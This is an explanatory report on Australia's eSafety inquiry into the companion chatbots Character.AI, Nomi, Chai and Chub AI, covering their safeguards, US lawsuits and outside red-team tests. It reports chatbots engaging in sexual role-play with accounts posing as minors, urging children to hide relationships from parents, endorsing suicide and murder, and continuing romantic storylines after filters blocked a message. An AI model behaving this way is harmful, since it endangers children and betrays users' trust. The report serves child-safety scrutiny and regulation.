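# Australia's eSafety report on companion chatbots and the protection of children

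## Companion chatbots, the four services and Australia's online safety regulator

On 24 March 2026 Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, published *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report on four companion chatbot services: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. A companion chatbot is one that its maker markets as a friend, partner or source of emotional support, often as a character. According to the report, none of the four had robust age checks between July and September 2025, the period the inquiry covered, and they relied instead on app store ratings or on users stating their own age. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users who wrote about self-harm to crisis support, and they ran some of their AI models without filters against unlawful or harmful material, including sexual material about children. Nomi and Chub AI had no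 staff dedicated to safety or moderation.

All of this information comes from the companies' written answers to a legal demand, which eSafety did not check with technical tests. The companies had little reason to invent gaps, so their admissions that a safeguard was missing are fairly strong evidence. Their claims that a safeguard existed or worked deserve more caution.

### How a companion chatbot works

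Each of these services runs on large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. A language model on its own has no fixed personality and keeps no record of earlier conversations. The service supplies the personality and the record, mostly by giving the model text that the user does not see.

When a user types a message to a chatbot playing a sarcastic ship's doctor, that message is the prompt. Before passing it to the model, the service typically puts other text in front of it: standing instructions about tone, role and limits (the system prompt), a description of the doctor's character and history, the most recent part of the conversation, and perhaps some stored facts about the user. The model uses all of this to generate a reply, called the output, which can be text, speech, images or video. The service assembles this material again for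 each new message and adds the latest exchange, so the doctor stays sarcastic and its replies can still include the user's name.

The feature the companies sell as memory is largely saved text that goes back into the model at the right moment. Character.AI users can choose information for a character to keep permanently, according to a guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site. Chub AI offered "Lorebooks", collections of background knowledge that users attach to a character, according to the App Store's *Chub AI* listing.

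Companies can also fine-tune the model itself, which means training it further on chosen examples, such as past conversations with users. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes Chai, Nomi and Character.AI as using both fine-tuning and system prompts to produce personas that stay consistent over time. These personas typically express affection, recall personal details and send unprompted messages. Fraser and colleagues point out that users generally know they are talking to software but can still become emotionally involved.

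On Character.AI, Chai and Chub AI, members of the public write characters for other people to use, so some of the instructions that shape a reply come from a stranger rather than the company. A company that wants to keep out harmful material can therefore check the training data, the character descriptions, the prompts and the outputs.

### Where companions end and assistants begin

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is a chatbot that its maker markets for tasks and information. Companion chatbots use the same underlying technology, but companies set them up and sell them differently. Writers at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) single out the companions' characters, which present themselves as friends, romantic partners or anime figures with distinct personalities and tend to affirm whatever the user tells them.

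The distinction between AI tools for connection and tools for getting things done has never been firm, and it is getting harder to draw. *Talking to machines*, eSafety's August 2026 survey report, makes this distinction but adds that both kinds now offer memory, personalisation and human-like interaction. The way people use the tools blurs it further. The *ChatGPT* entry in eSafety's app guide lists conversation and personal support among the assistant's common uses. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) argues that teenagers who want a confidant overwhelmingly turn to ChatGPT, and that lawmakers who worry about romance are focusing on the wrong thing.

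Legislators who regulate companion chatbots have to decide which chatbots count as companions. New York's law exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical help, while California's exempts only those "used only for" such purposes. Fraser and colleagues conclude that California's law covers ChatGPT and that New York's may. Australia's codes mostly avoid this problem because they apply according to what a service can generate, not whether it simulates companionship. However, eSafety's March 2026 report covered only companion chatbots, although far more Australian children use AI assistants.

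### The four services

More than 100 companion chatbots were available by early 2025, according to eSafety's *AI chatbots and companions*, an advisory for families. The four services in the inquiry differ considerably in size. In early 2026, eSafety surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 and found that 5% had ever used Character.AI, 1% Chai, 0.4% Chub AI and 0.3% Nomi. The last two figures each represent fewer than ten children.

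Character.AI is the best known of the four services. Its owner, the Californian company Character Technologies, markets it as "AI that feels alive". Users talk by text or voice with characters that they or other users have made, many of them based on celebrities or fictional figures. The service is mostly free, with an optional subscription. Its stated minimum age is 13, the lowest eSafety lists for any of the four, but the company has barred under-18s from open-ended chat since 25 November 2025, according to eSafety's *Character.AI*. Character.AI is also the strictest of the four on sexual content. The company's rules, as preserved in ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Community Guidelines*, prohibit pornographic content and nudity, and the company told eSafety that it filtered such material for everyone and more heavily for users under 18. In October 2025 eSafety said the service had nearly 160,000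 monthly active users in Australia as of June that year, describing the figure as "reported" without naming its source.

Chub AI began as a reaction against those rules. Its founder, who goes by the pseudonym Lore, told Fortune that he built the site because Character.AI would not "allow certain things" (Weiss and Sternlicht, 2024, *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*). The site, whose name is short for Character Hub, opened in March 2023 as a catalogue of character cards, each with a picture and a short role-play scenario. That July it added its own chat service, which ran on Llama 2, a language model that Meta had released for anyone to download and adapt. Subscriptions started at $5 a month, and by January 2024 Lore was claiming more than $1 million in annualised revenue. He told Fortune that he moderated only the images that advertise the characters, not the text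 that drives the role-play. Apple's store rated the app 17+, and during the reporting period users could switch sexual and other "not safe for work" material on or off. The company, Chub AI Inc., has since withdrawn the service from Australia.

Chai, from Chai Research Corp. of Palo Alto, California, centres on role-play and stories. Users chat with bots that others have made or build their own, and a bot may send messages while the user is offline to invite them back. The service is for adults only. eSafety's *Chai AI* describes it as "uncensored", with sexual and violent themes that can appear unprompted. Chai Research's *End User License Agreement* (2026), in its current version of 28 July, allows fictional "adult-oriented content" but bans sexually explicit images and videos, and cites Australia's Online Safety Act. Those terms postdate the inquiry by months, so they do not show what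 Chai allowed in 2025. At that time, users could turn "not safe for work" material on and off, as they could on Chub AI.

Of the four services, Nomi comes closest to the popular idea of an artificial partner. Its developer, Glimpse.AI, describes it in the App Store's *Nomi* listing as an "AI Companion with a Soul" that learns a user's likes and quirks over time. A new user names the companion, chooses friendship, romance, mentoring or a custom relationship, and picks traits such as affectionate, flirty or shy. The companion can send "selfies", and an optional setting lets it message the user about what it has supposedly been doing between conversations. Unlike characters on the other three services, a Nomi stays with the person who made it. The stated minimum age is 18. eSafety's *Nomi.AI* records that the service permits conversations with sexual and violent themes, though Digital Trends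 observed that the company does not advertise it as a sexual product. Nomi has free and paid plans. The company had seven staff in September 2025, which helps explain, but does not excuse, its lack of a safety team.

Three of the four services permitted sexual material to some degree. Protecting children on those three depended almost entirely on whether the service could tell a child from an adult.

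### The material and the safeguards

Australian law defines child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) material broadly. The definition covers images and videos of abuse, and also material that sexualises a child without showing any abuse. It includes text, drawings and AI-generated images. The person depicted need only appear to be under 18.

That breadth matters for chatbots because much of what they produce is written fiction. Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Weiss and Sternlicht that where someone acts out fantasies with a computer and no real person takes part, "it's going to be hard to impose liability" in the United States. Chub AI's founder used the same reasoning. In Australia, a sexual role-play with a 13-year-old character is CSEA material with or without a picture. Company rules are sometimes narrower. The clause on child exploitation in Chai's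 2026 terms refers to depictions of minors "engaged in explicit sexual conduct", while the Australian definition also covers exploitative descriptions of a child who is not engaged in sexual activity.

Five safeguards recur throughout the companies' answers.

- Age assurance is any method of verifying, estimating or inferring a user's age, as opposed to self-declaration, where the user states an age and nobody checks it.
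- A classifier is a model that labels text or images, for example as sexual or as being about self-harm, so that the service can block them.
- A blocklist is a list of words or phrases that trigger a block.
- Matching against known abuse images means comparing a digital fingerprint of a picture, called a hash, with the fingerprints of pictures that investigators have already confirmed as abuse.
- Red-teaming is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail.

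A blocklist costs little, but a misspelling or a euphemism will often get past it. Hash matching is dependable for pictures already in a database, such as the one maintained by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), but it cannot detect new ones, which are what an image generator makes. For new material, a service needs classifiers, which also make mistakes. It needs them on outputs as well as prompts, because an innocent-looking prompt can still lead to a harmful reply.

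### eSafety and its two tools

eSafety is the office of the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, and draws its powers from the Online Safety Act 2021. Part of its work is handling complaints from the public about cyberbullying of children, abuse of adults, intimate images that someone shares without consent, and illegal content. The rest, as eSafety's *Industry regulation* sets out, concerns the systems that companies run, and there the regulator has two quite different instruments.

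One is the Basic Online Safety Expectations (the Expectations), which describe the steps the government expects online services to take to keep Australians safe. The communications minister sets them, and they are broad. For instance, services should make the best interests of the child a primary consideration in their design and ensure that people can use generative AI features safely. Compliance "is not mandatory", according to eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations Regulatory Guidance* (2025). However, eSafety can send a company a transparency notice, which legally requires it to report on how it meets the Expectations, and a company that ignores the notice risks civil penalties. If the report reveals poor practice, eSafety can put pressure on the company's reputation by publishing it and formally declaring that the company falls short.

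The other instrument is the set of binding codes and standards. Industry associations draft the codes, and eSafety registers them if they protect the public well enough. Otherwise, the Commissioner can write a standard. eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* divides them into two sets. The Unlawful Material Codes and Standards cover the worst content, such as child sexual exploitation and abuse material and pro-terror material. The Age-Restricted Material Codes aim to keep pornography, self-harm material and similar content away from under-18s. Both sets can apply to companion chatbots, and a company that breaches a direction to comply faces penalties of up to A$49.5 million, according to eSafety.

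Only the first set applied to the four services in the months that the March 2026 report describes. By July 2025, eSafety's *AI companions information sheet* (2025) listed companion apps among the high-risk AI services that had to adopt safeguards under the unlawful-material standard. The age-restricted code that expressly mentions companion chatbots, eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025), took effect on 9 March 2026, fifteen days before the report was published. A missing age check in August 2025 could therefore count against a company under the Expectations but did not breach that code. A missing filter for CSEA material was potentially more serious, because an enforceable standard was already in force and eSafety may use a company's answers to a notice to assess its compliance with a code or standard.

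## Tests, court cases and press reports before the Australian notices, 2024 to October 2025

eSafety questioned the four companies in October 2025. By then, families in the United States had sued Character.AI over harm to their children, adults posing as teenagers had tested Character.AI and Nomi, and Australian journalists had begun to report local cases. The evidence is uneven, and most of it concerns Character.AI.

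### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, took his own life in February 2024 (Gulf News, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*). That October his mother, Megan Garcia, brought the first of a series of lawsuits by parents against Character Technologies. Setzer had been struggling with his mental health and had held sexualised conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The lawsuit's gravest allegation is that the chatbot encouraged him to kill himself.

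Families in Texas, Colorado and New York also sued. Fortune (2026) reported that one case concerned a 17-year-old whose chatbot allegedly encouraged self-harm and presented murdering his parents as a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. In some cases no one had died, and parents complained that the service had given their children sexual content or encouraged violence. According to Newsday, the families also named Google as a defendant because of its ties to the company after it hired the two founders in 2024.

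Garcia made claims in both strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, a court can hold a company responsible for harm from a product without proof that the company was careless. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, has opposed strict liability for AI, arguing that it would discourage companies from releasing systems that do more good than harm. Garcia's negligence claim depended on showing that Character Technologies had chosen unreasonably dangerous designs and failed to take ordinary care with customers who were minors. For either claim, she would have had to prove that the service caused her son's death.

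Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026. Character.AI settled five cases, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a republished CNN article. The parties did not disclose the terms, and Fortune found no admission of liability in the court filings. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or, for good cause, reopen the case. Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) described the settlements as the first resolutions in a wave of such lawsuits against AI companies.

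Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost and publicity of a trial, so the agreements neither confirm nor refute the allegations. The cases show how serious the harm can be when a vulnerable child becomes attached to a chatbot, but not how many children are in similar danger. Where a teenager was already unwell, the chatbot's role is also hard to separate from other causes.

### Adults posing as children

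Character.AI responded to the lawsuits with new safeguards for teenagers. In December 2024 it announced limits on what teenage users could write to its characters and what the characters could write back. In March 2025 it added a weekly email that let parents see how long their child had spent on the service and with which characters. In November 2025 it ended open-ended chat for minors. The main outside tests took place before then, while 13-year-olds could still talk to its characters, so they give some idea of how well the earlier safeguards worked.

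Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families, published the first large assessment on 30 April 2025. It worked with the Brainstorm Lab, a mental health research group at Stanford's medical school. The services tested included Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, another companion chatbot, and The Markup (2025) also listed Snapchat's chatbot. Testers used some accounts modelled on teenagers and others modelled on adults, and tried to draw out harmful replies. Their categories came from earlier research on harm in relationships between people and AI, and included sexual misconduct, physical aggression, manipulation, verbal abuse, substance abuse and self-harm. A reply counted as harmful if it simulated, encouraged or trivialised the behaviour.

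Character.AI's safeguards for teenagers worked some of the time, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025). The platform refused many sexual prompts from teenage accounts, and it generally answered obvious statements about self-harm with a suicide hotline or another suitable response. But in one voice conversation, a character was willing to engage in sexual behaviour with an account modelled on a 14-year-old, even though the tester had stated the age explicitly. For some testers, the restrictions on teenage accounts seemed to be entirely missing from voice conversations.

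Testers also found poor responses to subtler signs of distress. In one conversation, a tester described hearing voices, not eating and other symptoms of mania. The character had expressed concern in earlier replies, but responded enthusiastically when the tester proposed a camping trip away from other people. A keyword filter is unlikely to catch such an exchange, because the danger lies in the combination of the symptoms and the plan.

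The results for Nomi are less detailed. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) reports that testers found it easy to get past the age gates on these services and to elicit sexual role-play. The organisation's *Social AI Companions* adds that some companions, which it does not name, took part in sexual role-play describing underage boys after repeated hesitation and very little prodding. Text of that kind can be CSEA material under Australia's definition.

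In comments published by Egypt Independent, Alex Cardinell, the chief executive of Nomi's developer, supported stronger age checks "so long as those mechanisms fully maintain user privacy and anonymity" and said adult users had found meaningful support in the service. Nina Vasan, who directs the Brainstorm Lab, called Character.AI's decision to admit teenagers at all "reckless".

Common Sense Media concluded that no one under 18 should use companion chatbots. Its testers were trying to make the services fail, and it published selected examples rather than a failure rate. It was also campaigning for bills in California and New York to regulate companion chatbots, and in its assessment it presented as fact the unproven claim that a chatbot encouraged Setzer to kill himself. The screenshots are still good evidence of what the characters wrote, but they don't show what a typical teenager would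 experience.

ParentsTogether Action, a US parents' advocacy group, ran a more systematic test of Character.AI with the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign. Adult researchers created accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15. They registered four of the accounts with the child's age, but registered the fifth, for a 12-year-old, with an age of 13 because the service did not accept anyone younger.

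For each child, the researchers picked ten characters that might appeal to someone of that age, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes and gave the child's age within the first five, so the service had two indications that the user was a minor. The researchers then dropped characters that merely echoed the user and held further conversations of 30 to 60 minutes with the remaining 26. They talked to the characters for about 50 hours in total.

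ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) counted each reply containing harmful content as one harmful interaction, however many sentences it had. It recorded 669 harmful interactions, an average of about one every five minutes. Grooming and sexual exploitation was the largest category.

| Category | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
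| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

All the grooming conversations involved characters with adult personas. These characters flirted with the child accounts, simulated sexual acts and in several cases urged the child to keep the relationship secret from their parents. In the second category, characters claimed to be real humans and complained of feeling abandoned while the child was away. In one conversation that raised mental health risks, a character advised a 13-year-old on how to hide from her parents that she had stopped taking prescribed medication.

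In several of these role-plays, Character.AI's filters blocked the most explicit message, but the character then continued the romantic storyline. One character reacted to a block by pressing the 12-year-old to move to a "private" chat, although the chat was already private. In another conversation, a character asked a girl her age and the service stopped her from typing "13". These exchanges suggest that the filters checked messages one at a time and took little account of where a conversation was heading. Grooming is hard to detect that way because many of its steps look harmless on their own.

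The researchers also published their own character, which became available to the public immediately with no visible safety review. Searches turned up characters presented as young children, which the researchers did not test. They noted that Character.AI did not verify any user's age as of August 2025, which falls within the period eSafety later asked about.

The parents' weekly email was not part of setting up an account, so parents received it only if a teenager found the option and added a parent's address. Many parents would not have known to ask for it. Testifying to the US Senate for Common Sense Media, Robbie Torney said that 37% of parents knew that their teenager used AI (*Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025).

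The average of one harmful reply every five minutes needs careful interpretation because the researchers raised sensitive topics themselves in some conversations and carried on where a real child might have stopped. Excluding unresponsive characters probably also raised the count. However, the characters were popular, the children's ages were clear, and the groups published full transcripts. The tests are good evidence that the safeguards for teenagers could fail in many different conversations, but they do not show how often those safeguards would fail for an ordinary user.

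A survey by Common Sense Media comes closer to showing ordinary use. It questioned 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025, according to MediaPost's *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says*. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports that about one in three teenage users of AI companions had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. The discomfort could have come from anything between an odd remark and a sexual advance, so even this figure does not measure how often teenagers encounter serious harm.

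### Simulated health crises

Two studies in medical journals looked at what chatbots do when a teenager appears to need help. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), Andrew Clark of Boston University's medical school tested ten chatbots, including Nomi and two therapist characters on Character.AI, by posing as three troubled teenagers. Each teenager asked the chatbot to endorse two dangerous or unwise plans, such as dropping out of school, dating a much older teacher or spending a month without human contact. One plan was a euphemism for suicide. Clark pressed for a clear answer and counted only explicit support as an endorsement.

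Nomi did worst, endorsing five of the six plans according to the study's table, although the averages in the text imply it may have been four. The two Character.AI characters endorsed one and three. Clark reports 19 endorsements in 60 opportunities, but his tables add up to 20. The discrepancy does not affect the main result, that every chatbot endorsed at least one plan.

Nomi and Replika missed the meaning of the euphemism for suicide. Yet all ten chatbots responded immediately to explicit suggestions of suicide or violence, much as Character.AI did in Common Sense Media's tests. Chatbots in general have become much better at answering direct statements from simulated teenagers, according to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, but other tests still found serious failures to detect risk.

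Nomi required users to affirm that they were 18 or over when they set up an account, but then readily agreed to counsel someone who gave a much younger age. It also presented itself as a licensed therapist, though not a human one. Clark's study was a small pilot in which one researcher chose the chatbots, held the conversations and scored the answers. It shows that these responses can happen in a plausible situation, but running the scenarios once gives little evidence of how consistently Nomi would repeat them.

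*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025), the larger study, compared 15 companion chatbots with 10 AI assistants. One investigator ran three scenarios with each chatbot, in which a teenager disclosed suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault or substance use, making 75 conversations. Two paediatricians then rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them. The study appeared in *JAMA Network Open* on 23 October 2025, a week after eSafety sent its notices, but the researchers had finished their analysis by July.

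| Result | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) | AI assistants (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate response | 10 (22%) | 25 (83%) |
| Empathetic response | 19 (42%) | 28 (93%) |
| Understandable response | 32 (71%) | 29 (97%) |
| Recognised the need for professional or emergency help | 18 (40%) | 27 (90%) |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 5 (11%) | 22 (73%) |

The first three rows count only responses with the highest rating. The companions did worse than the assistants on every measure, including empathy, the quality companies promote them for. The gap in referrals matters most here, because eSafety later asked the four companies how they responded to users in crisis. Even the assistants gave no specific resource in more than a quarter of their conversations.

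All ten assistants had a published policy on self-harm, compared with seven of the 15 companions. Brewster and colleagues recorded "age verification" at nine of the 25 services, but they counted self-declaration, such as entering a date of birth.

This is the best of the early comparisons, because the scenarios were the same for every chatbot and the raters could not favour one type. But it involved only three conversations per chatbot, and the team did not compare the answers with those of human clinicians. For that reason, lead author Ryan Brewster cautioned in Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, "it is hard to make a general statement about quality". The study's main text does not name the chatbots, and the team excluded services with pornographic content. The results therefore describe companion chatbots as a group and cannot be attributed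 to any of the four in eSafety's inquiry.

### Reports from Australia

The most serious Australian case came from a youth counsellor in August 2025. Her client, a lonely 13-year-old boy in Victoria, had more than 50 browser tabs open with different AI characters, which he regarded as friends. Some told him that he was ugly and had no chance of making friends. She said that when he was suicidal and asked one of them for help, it told him to kill himself and egged him on. Her account appears in McLennan (2025), *AI chatbots accused of encouraging teen suicide as experts sound alarm*, published by triple j hack, a youth current affairs programme of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC).

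The programme could not verify the story because of the counsellor's duty of confidentiality, and the article does not name the service. The counsellor saw the boy's browser, but her account of the conversation about suicide may rest on what he told her. The story is a credible reason to investigate but does not justify blaming a particular company. The counsellor warned against judging young people who turn to AI, because those without a community can find validation and warmth in it.

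Nomi is the only one of the four services that these Australian reports identify. Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney, who co-wrote *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, told the programme that he had opened a Nomi account with a disposable email address and a false date of birth. He then made harmful requests to see where the chatbot would stop, and said that it never did. By his account, it gave detailed instructions for causing severe harm, including ideas for kidnapping and abusing a child, and went further than he had asked. Ciriello passed his material to the police.

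An earlier article in The Conversation had made similar accusations against Nomi that April. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists it as *An AI companion chatbot is inciting self-harm, sexual violence and terror attacks* (2025). Cardinell responded to Ciriello's criticism by saying that a "core AI update" had dealt with many of the weaknesses, so the reports were "likely outdated". He also said several users had credited Nomi with saving their lives.

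In September RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported another Australian test of Nomi. Samuel McCarthy, an IT professional, posed as a teenage boy and told the chatbot that he sometimes hated his father. The chatbot suggested murdering the father, in a response that RNZ's *AI chatbot hatches murder scheme* (2025) described as violent and specific. Henry Fraser, a law lecturer at Queensland University of Technology and another co-author of *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, had seen the whole transcript. RNZ's report came nearly six weeks after the ABC published Cardinell's statement, but it is unclear whether McCarthy held the conversation before or after the update, so his test does not show whether the update worked.

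McCarthy's test of Nomi bears more directly on the protection of children than Ciriello's, because he began with something an angry teenager could easily say. Ciriello deliberately asked for dangerous material, as a malicious adult might. Each test was one person's attempt rather than a controlled study, but together with Clark's results they make it hard to dismiss Nomi's failures as a one-off.

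The tests that named their subjects covered Character.AI and Nomi, but not Chai or Chub AI. Outsiders also could not see which filters a company ran, or on which of its models. eSafety could demand that information, and it did so from all four companies on 16 October 2025.

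## The legal notices of October 2025 and how the report was made

eSafety made its demand through transparency notices under section 56(2) of the Online Safety Act 2021. That section lets the Commissioner require an online service to report on how far it met the Expectations during a stated period, in whatever form the notice prescribes. eSafety calls these notices "non-periodic" because the company reports only once. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* distinguishes them from periodic notices, which make a company report at regular intervals, and from information requests, which carry no civil penalty.

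### The penalty for not answering

The Expectations are not binding, but companies must answer a notice. Section 57 of the Act requires a company to comply "to the extent that the person is capable of doing so". The penalty for failing to comply is up to 500 penalty units, which a court can multiply by five for a corporation. At A$330 a unit, the maximum for a corporation is A$825,000.

When eSafety announced the notices, it gave that figure as a maximum "per day". Staff gave the same figure "per contravention" in an April 2026 briefing for a parliamentary hearing, later released in eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026). The two descriptions agree only if each day without a proper answer counts as a new contravention.

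A case against X Corp, which owns the social network X, suggests that the daily figure can overstate the real risk. X Corp failed to answer parts of a 2023 notice properly for more than five weeks. In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026), Justice Wheelahan accepted that the maximum penalty for the whole breach was A$687,500 and ordered the company to pay A$650,000. The two sides had agreed on both sums, so the court did not have to settle a dispute about how to count the days.

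That order came three years after the notice. According to eSafety's briefing, the regulator had also formally warned Google over inadequate answers and given Telegram an infringement notice for A$957,780 for answering 160 days late. Telegram did not pay. eSafety has publicly criticised X Corp for answering a separate notice inaccurately. Companies therefore had reason to take the October 2025 notices seriously, although a blank or late answer is much easier to detect than a false one.

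### From draft notice to published summary

Character.AI had received a draft with the questions it was likely to face by 17 September 2025, before the formal notices were issued, according to a staff briefing in eSafety's *LOG 152 Document Set* (2026). This was at least 13 days before the end of the reporting period, which ran from 1 July to 30 September. Some questions, including those on staffing and age checks, were about the company's position on 30 September. The warning gave Character.AI a chance to improve its answers, which makes any remaining gaps more telling.

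Chub AI withdrew its service from Australia on 1 October, during preliminary discussions with eSafety about child protection and 15 days before the formal notice. eSafety sent the notice anyway, because the process was already under way and the company might have brought the service back. eSafety's March 2026 press release lists the withdrawal among the changes since the companies received their notices, although it happened before then.

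eSafety gave all four companies their notices on 16 October and announced them on 23 October, as MLex (2025) reported. The Act allows at least 28 days for a reply, so the deadline could not have fallen before 13 November. According to eSafety's guidance, companies must complete a template and answer every question truthfully and in the form it specifies. A yes-or-no question requires a yes or a no, and a question about "all" tools requires a complete list. The notice in the X Corp case gives an idea of the format. It had 31 questions, which typically began with a request for a yes, a no or a number and then asked for an explanation.

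A company cannot refuse to answer on the grounds that the information is commercially confidential or might incriminate it. It can challenge the notice, either within eSafety or before the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. X Corp challenged an earlier notice about Grok, a chatbot available on X, at the tribunal, which sent the decision back to eSafety.

After answering, a company may ask eSafety to keep particular details private and explain why they should be. eSafety considers those requests and writes a summary for publication. In this inquiry the exchanges continued for months, and the report quotes an update from Chai describing its service as of 8 March 2026. eSafety published the report on 24 March.

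The Act requires a non-periodic notice to cover a reporting period of at least six months, but eSafety's report gives a period of three months and does not explain the difference. A company contesting its notice might have raised this discrepancy, but it does not make the answers less informative about those three months.

The March 2026 document is the complete published summary of the companies' answers, and eSafety's website lists it simply as the "March 2026 report", but some readers also mistook it for a preliminary version. Digital Policy Alert's *Australia* (2026), an entry in an online tracker of technology regulation, calls it "interim findings" and lists the full report as expected in May 2026. May was the expected release date for a separate report on eSafety's survey of children, which came out in August. The March report included early results from that survey, cited it as "forthcoming"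 and gave the May date in a note.

### Why eSafety chose these four

Before sending a notice, the Commissioner must consider several factors set out in the Act, including recent complaints to eSafety about the service, earlier breaches of the reporting rules, and weaknesses in the company's safety practices or terms of use. She may also consider anything else she thinks relevant. eSafety's guidance gives examples, such as whether children use the service and what journalists, academics or campaigners have found.

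There was plenty of such evidence about Character.AI. The September briefing noted a second wrongful-death lawsuit and a new inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, into seven companies' chatbots. It also said eSafety planned to focus its 2025–26 notices on generative AI.

In its report, eSafety describes the four as among the most popular companion services for Australian children. The survey figures it gives with that description date from 2026, so eSafety cannot have used them to choose the services the year before. The figures also provide little evidence that Nomi and Chub AI were popular, since hardly any of the surveyed children had used either.

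eSafety did not send notices to ChatGPT, despite its popularity, or to Grok in October 2025. According to a prepared answer in the April 2026 briefing, eSafety considers Australian usage, the safety information already public, and the chance to improve a company's understanding of Australian rules. The answer adds that four recipients is generally the right number for a non-periodic notice, because more would delay the review and the report. X Corp had already received a notice about Grok's safeguards against pro-terror material.

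eSafety says that choosing these four did not in itself show greater concern about them than about other services, and that services it left out may comply better or worse. This is consistent with the Act, which makes known weaknesses one factor among several. Nor can the results stand for the market as a whole, because eSafety did not pick the companies at random.

### What the notices asked

The questions focused on the companies' systems, staff and procedures. They covered:

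- age assurance, and what happened when a company found a user below its minimum age;
- enforcement of the terms of service, including the number of confirmed reports of CSEA material, self-harm material and pornography;
- the number of staff working on safety and moderation;
- design choices affecting children, such as reminders that the companion is an AI;
- the AI models in use, where they came from, and how the company screened their training data;
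- red-teaming and other safety testing;
- tools for checking users' prompts and the models' outputs;
- ways of detecting that a conversation had taken a negative turn.

eSafety supplied definitions with the questions, which makes the four sets of answers easier to compare. "Pornography" included sexually explicit text as well as images, and "self-harm material" included material that encourages eating disorders. A company could not leave written role-play out of its answers on the ground that it involved no pictures.

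### How far to trust the answers

eSafety did not verify the companies' answers, although it does test services in other parts of its work. When it checks whether social media platforms are keeping out children under 16, for instance, it uses testing to validate the platforms' information, according to the April 2026 briefing. For the companion report it relied on the companies' duty to answer truthfully. The Commissioner later called for powers to inspect companies' systems directly.

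The public also has only eSafety's summary of the answers, so readers cannot check its wording against the originals or see how a company qualified its answers. eSafety withheld some information, including details that could affect public safety. The X Corp case shows a sound reason for doing so. Justice Wheelahan kept that company's answers confidential because they might have helped people get around its systems for detecting child abuse material.

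eSafety also converted the number of AI models each company used into percentages. This lets readers compare services of different sizes, but it gives every model the same weight. A missing filter on a rarely used image generator counts as much as one on the model that handles most conversations.

The data are global unless the report says otherwise, so the number of user reports about self-harm material, for example, does not show how many came from Australia or from Australian children. That number also depends on how readily users report what they see and on what the company's rules prohibit, so a low number is not evidence that a service is safe.

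eSafety also did not judge how well the companies' tools worked. It asked for each tool's error rate, meaning the share of its classifications that were wrong, but the published answers contain no numerical rates. Some of the companies said they did not have the figures. Section 57 requires a company to answer only as far as it can, so a company that had never measured a filter's performance could omit the error rate without breaking the law.

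For these reasons, a company's admission that it lacked a safeguard is stronger evidence than a claim that one worked. Character.AI had filters in 2025, yet researchers from ParentsTogether Action recorded hundreds of harmful replies. A company that admitted a gap also took a legal risk, because eSafety could use the answer to assess compliance with the binding codes and standards.

A company that said it lacked a tool eSafety asked about may use something else for the same purpose. All four companies said they did not use sentiment analysis, which classifies the emotional tone of text, but three described other ways of detecting trouble in a conversation.

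The report says that neither Chai nor Nomi "stated that they reported" CSEA material to the police or NCMEC. eSafety's press release says outright that they did not report it. That may well be right, but a company can leave something out of an answer without denying that it happened.

The findings were also partly out of date when they were published in March 2026. The reporting period had ended almost six months earlier, and by publication Chub AI had left Australia and Character.AI had stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s. The press release, *eSafety report shows AI companions are putting children at risk*, used the present tense in its title, although it also described changes the companies had made since the notices. The report therefore records what the companies said they were doing in the third quarter of 2025, and it describes their services in March 2026 only where nothing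 had changed.

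## Age checks and settings for children, July to September 2025

eSafety asked each company whether, on 30 September 2025, it used any technology to make sure that users were old enough under its own terms of service. None had a robust check: they relied on age ratings in Apple's and Google's app stores, on self-declaration at sign-up, or on both. eSafety did not publish the mix for each company, but the Commissioner said the four relied "primarily" on self-declaration, according to Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids*.

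Chai and Nomi accepted only adults, so an age check there only needed to keep out users under 18. Character.AI accepted users aged 13 and over and gave those under 18 a restricted version. On Character.AI, the date of birth a user typed in therefore determined both whether they could join and which version they got.

### Why these checks failed

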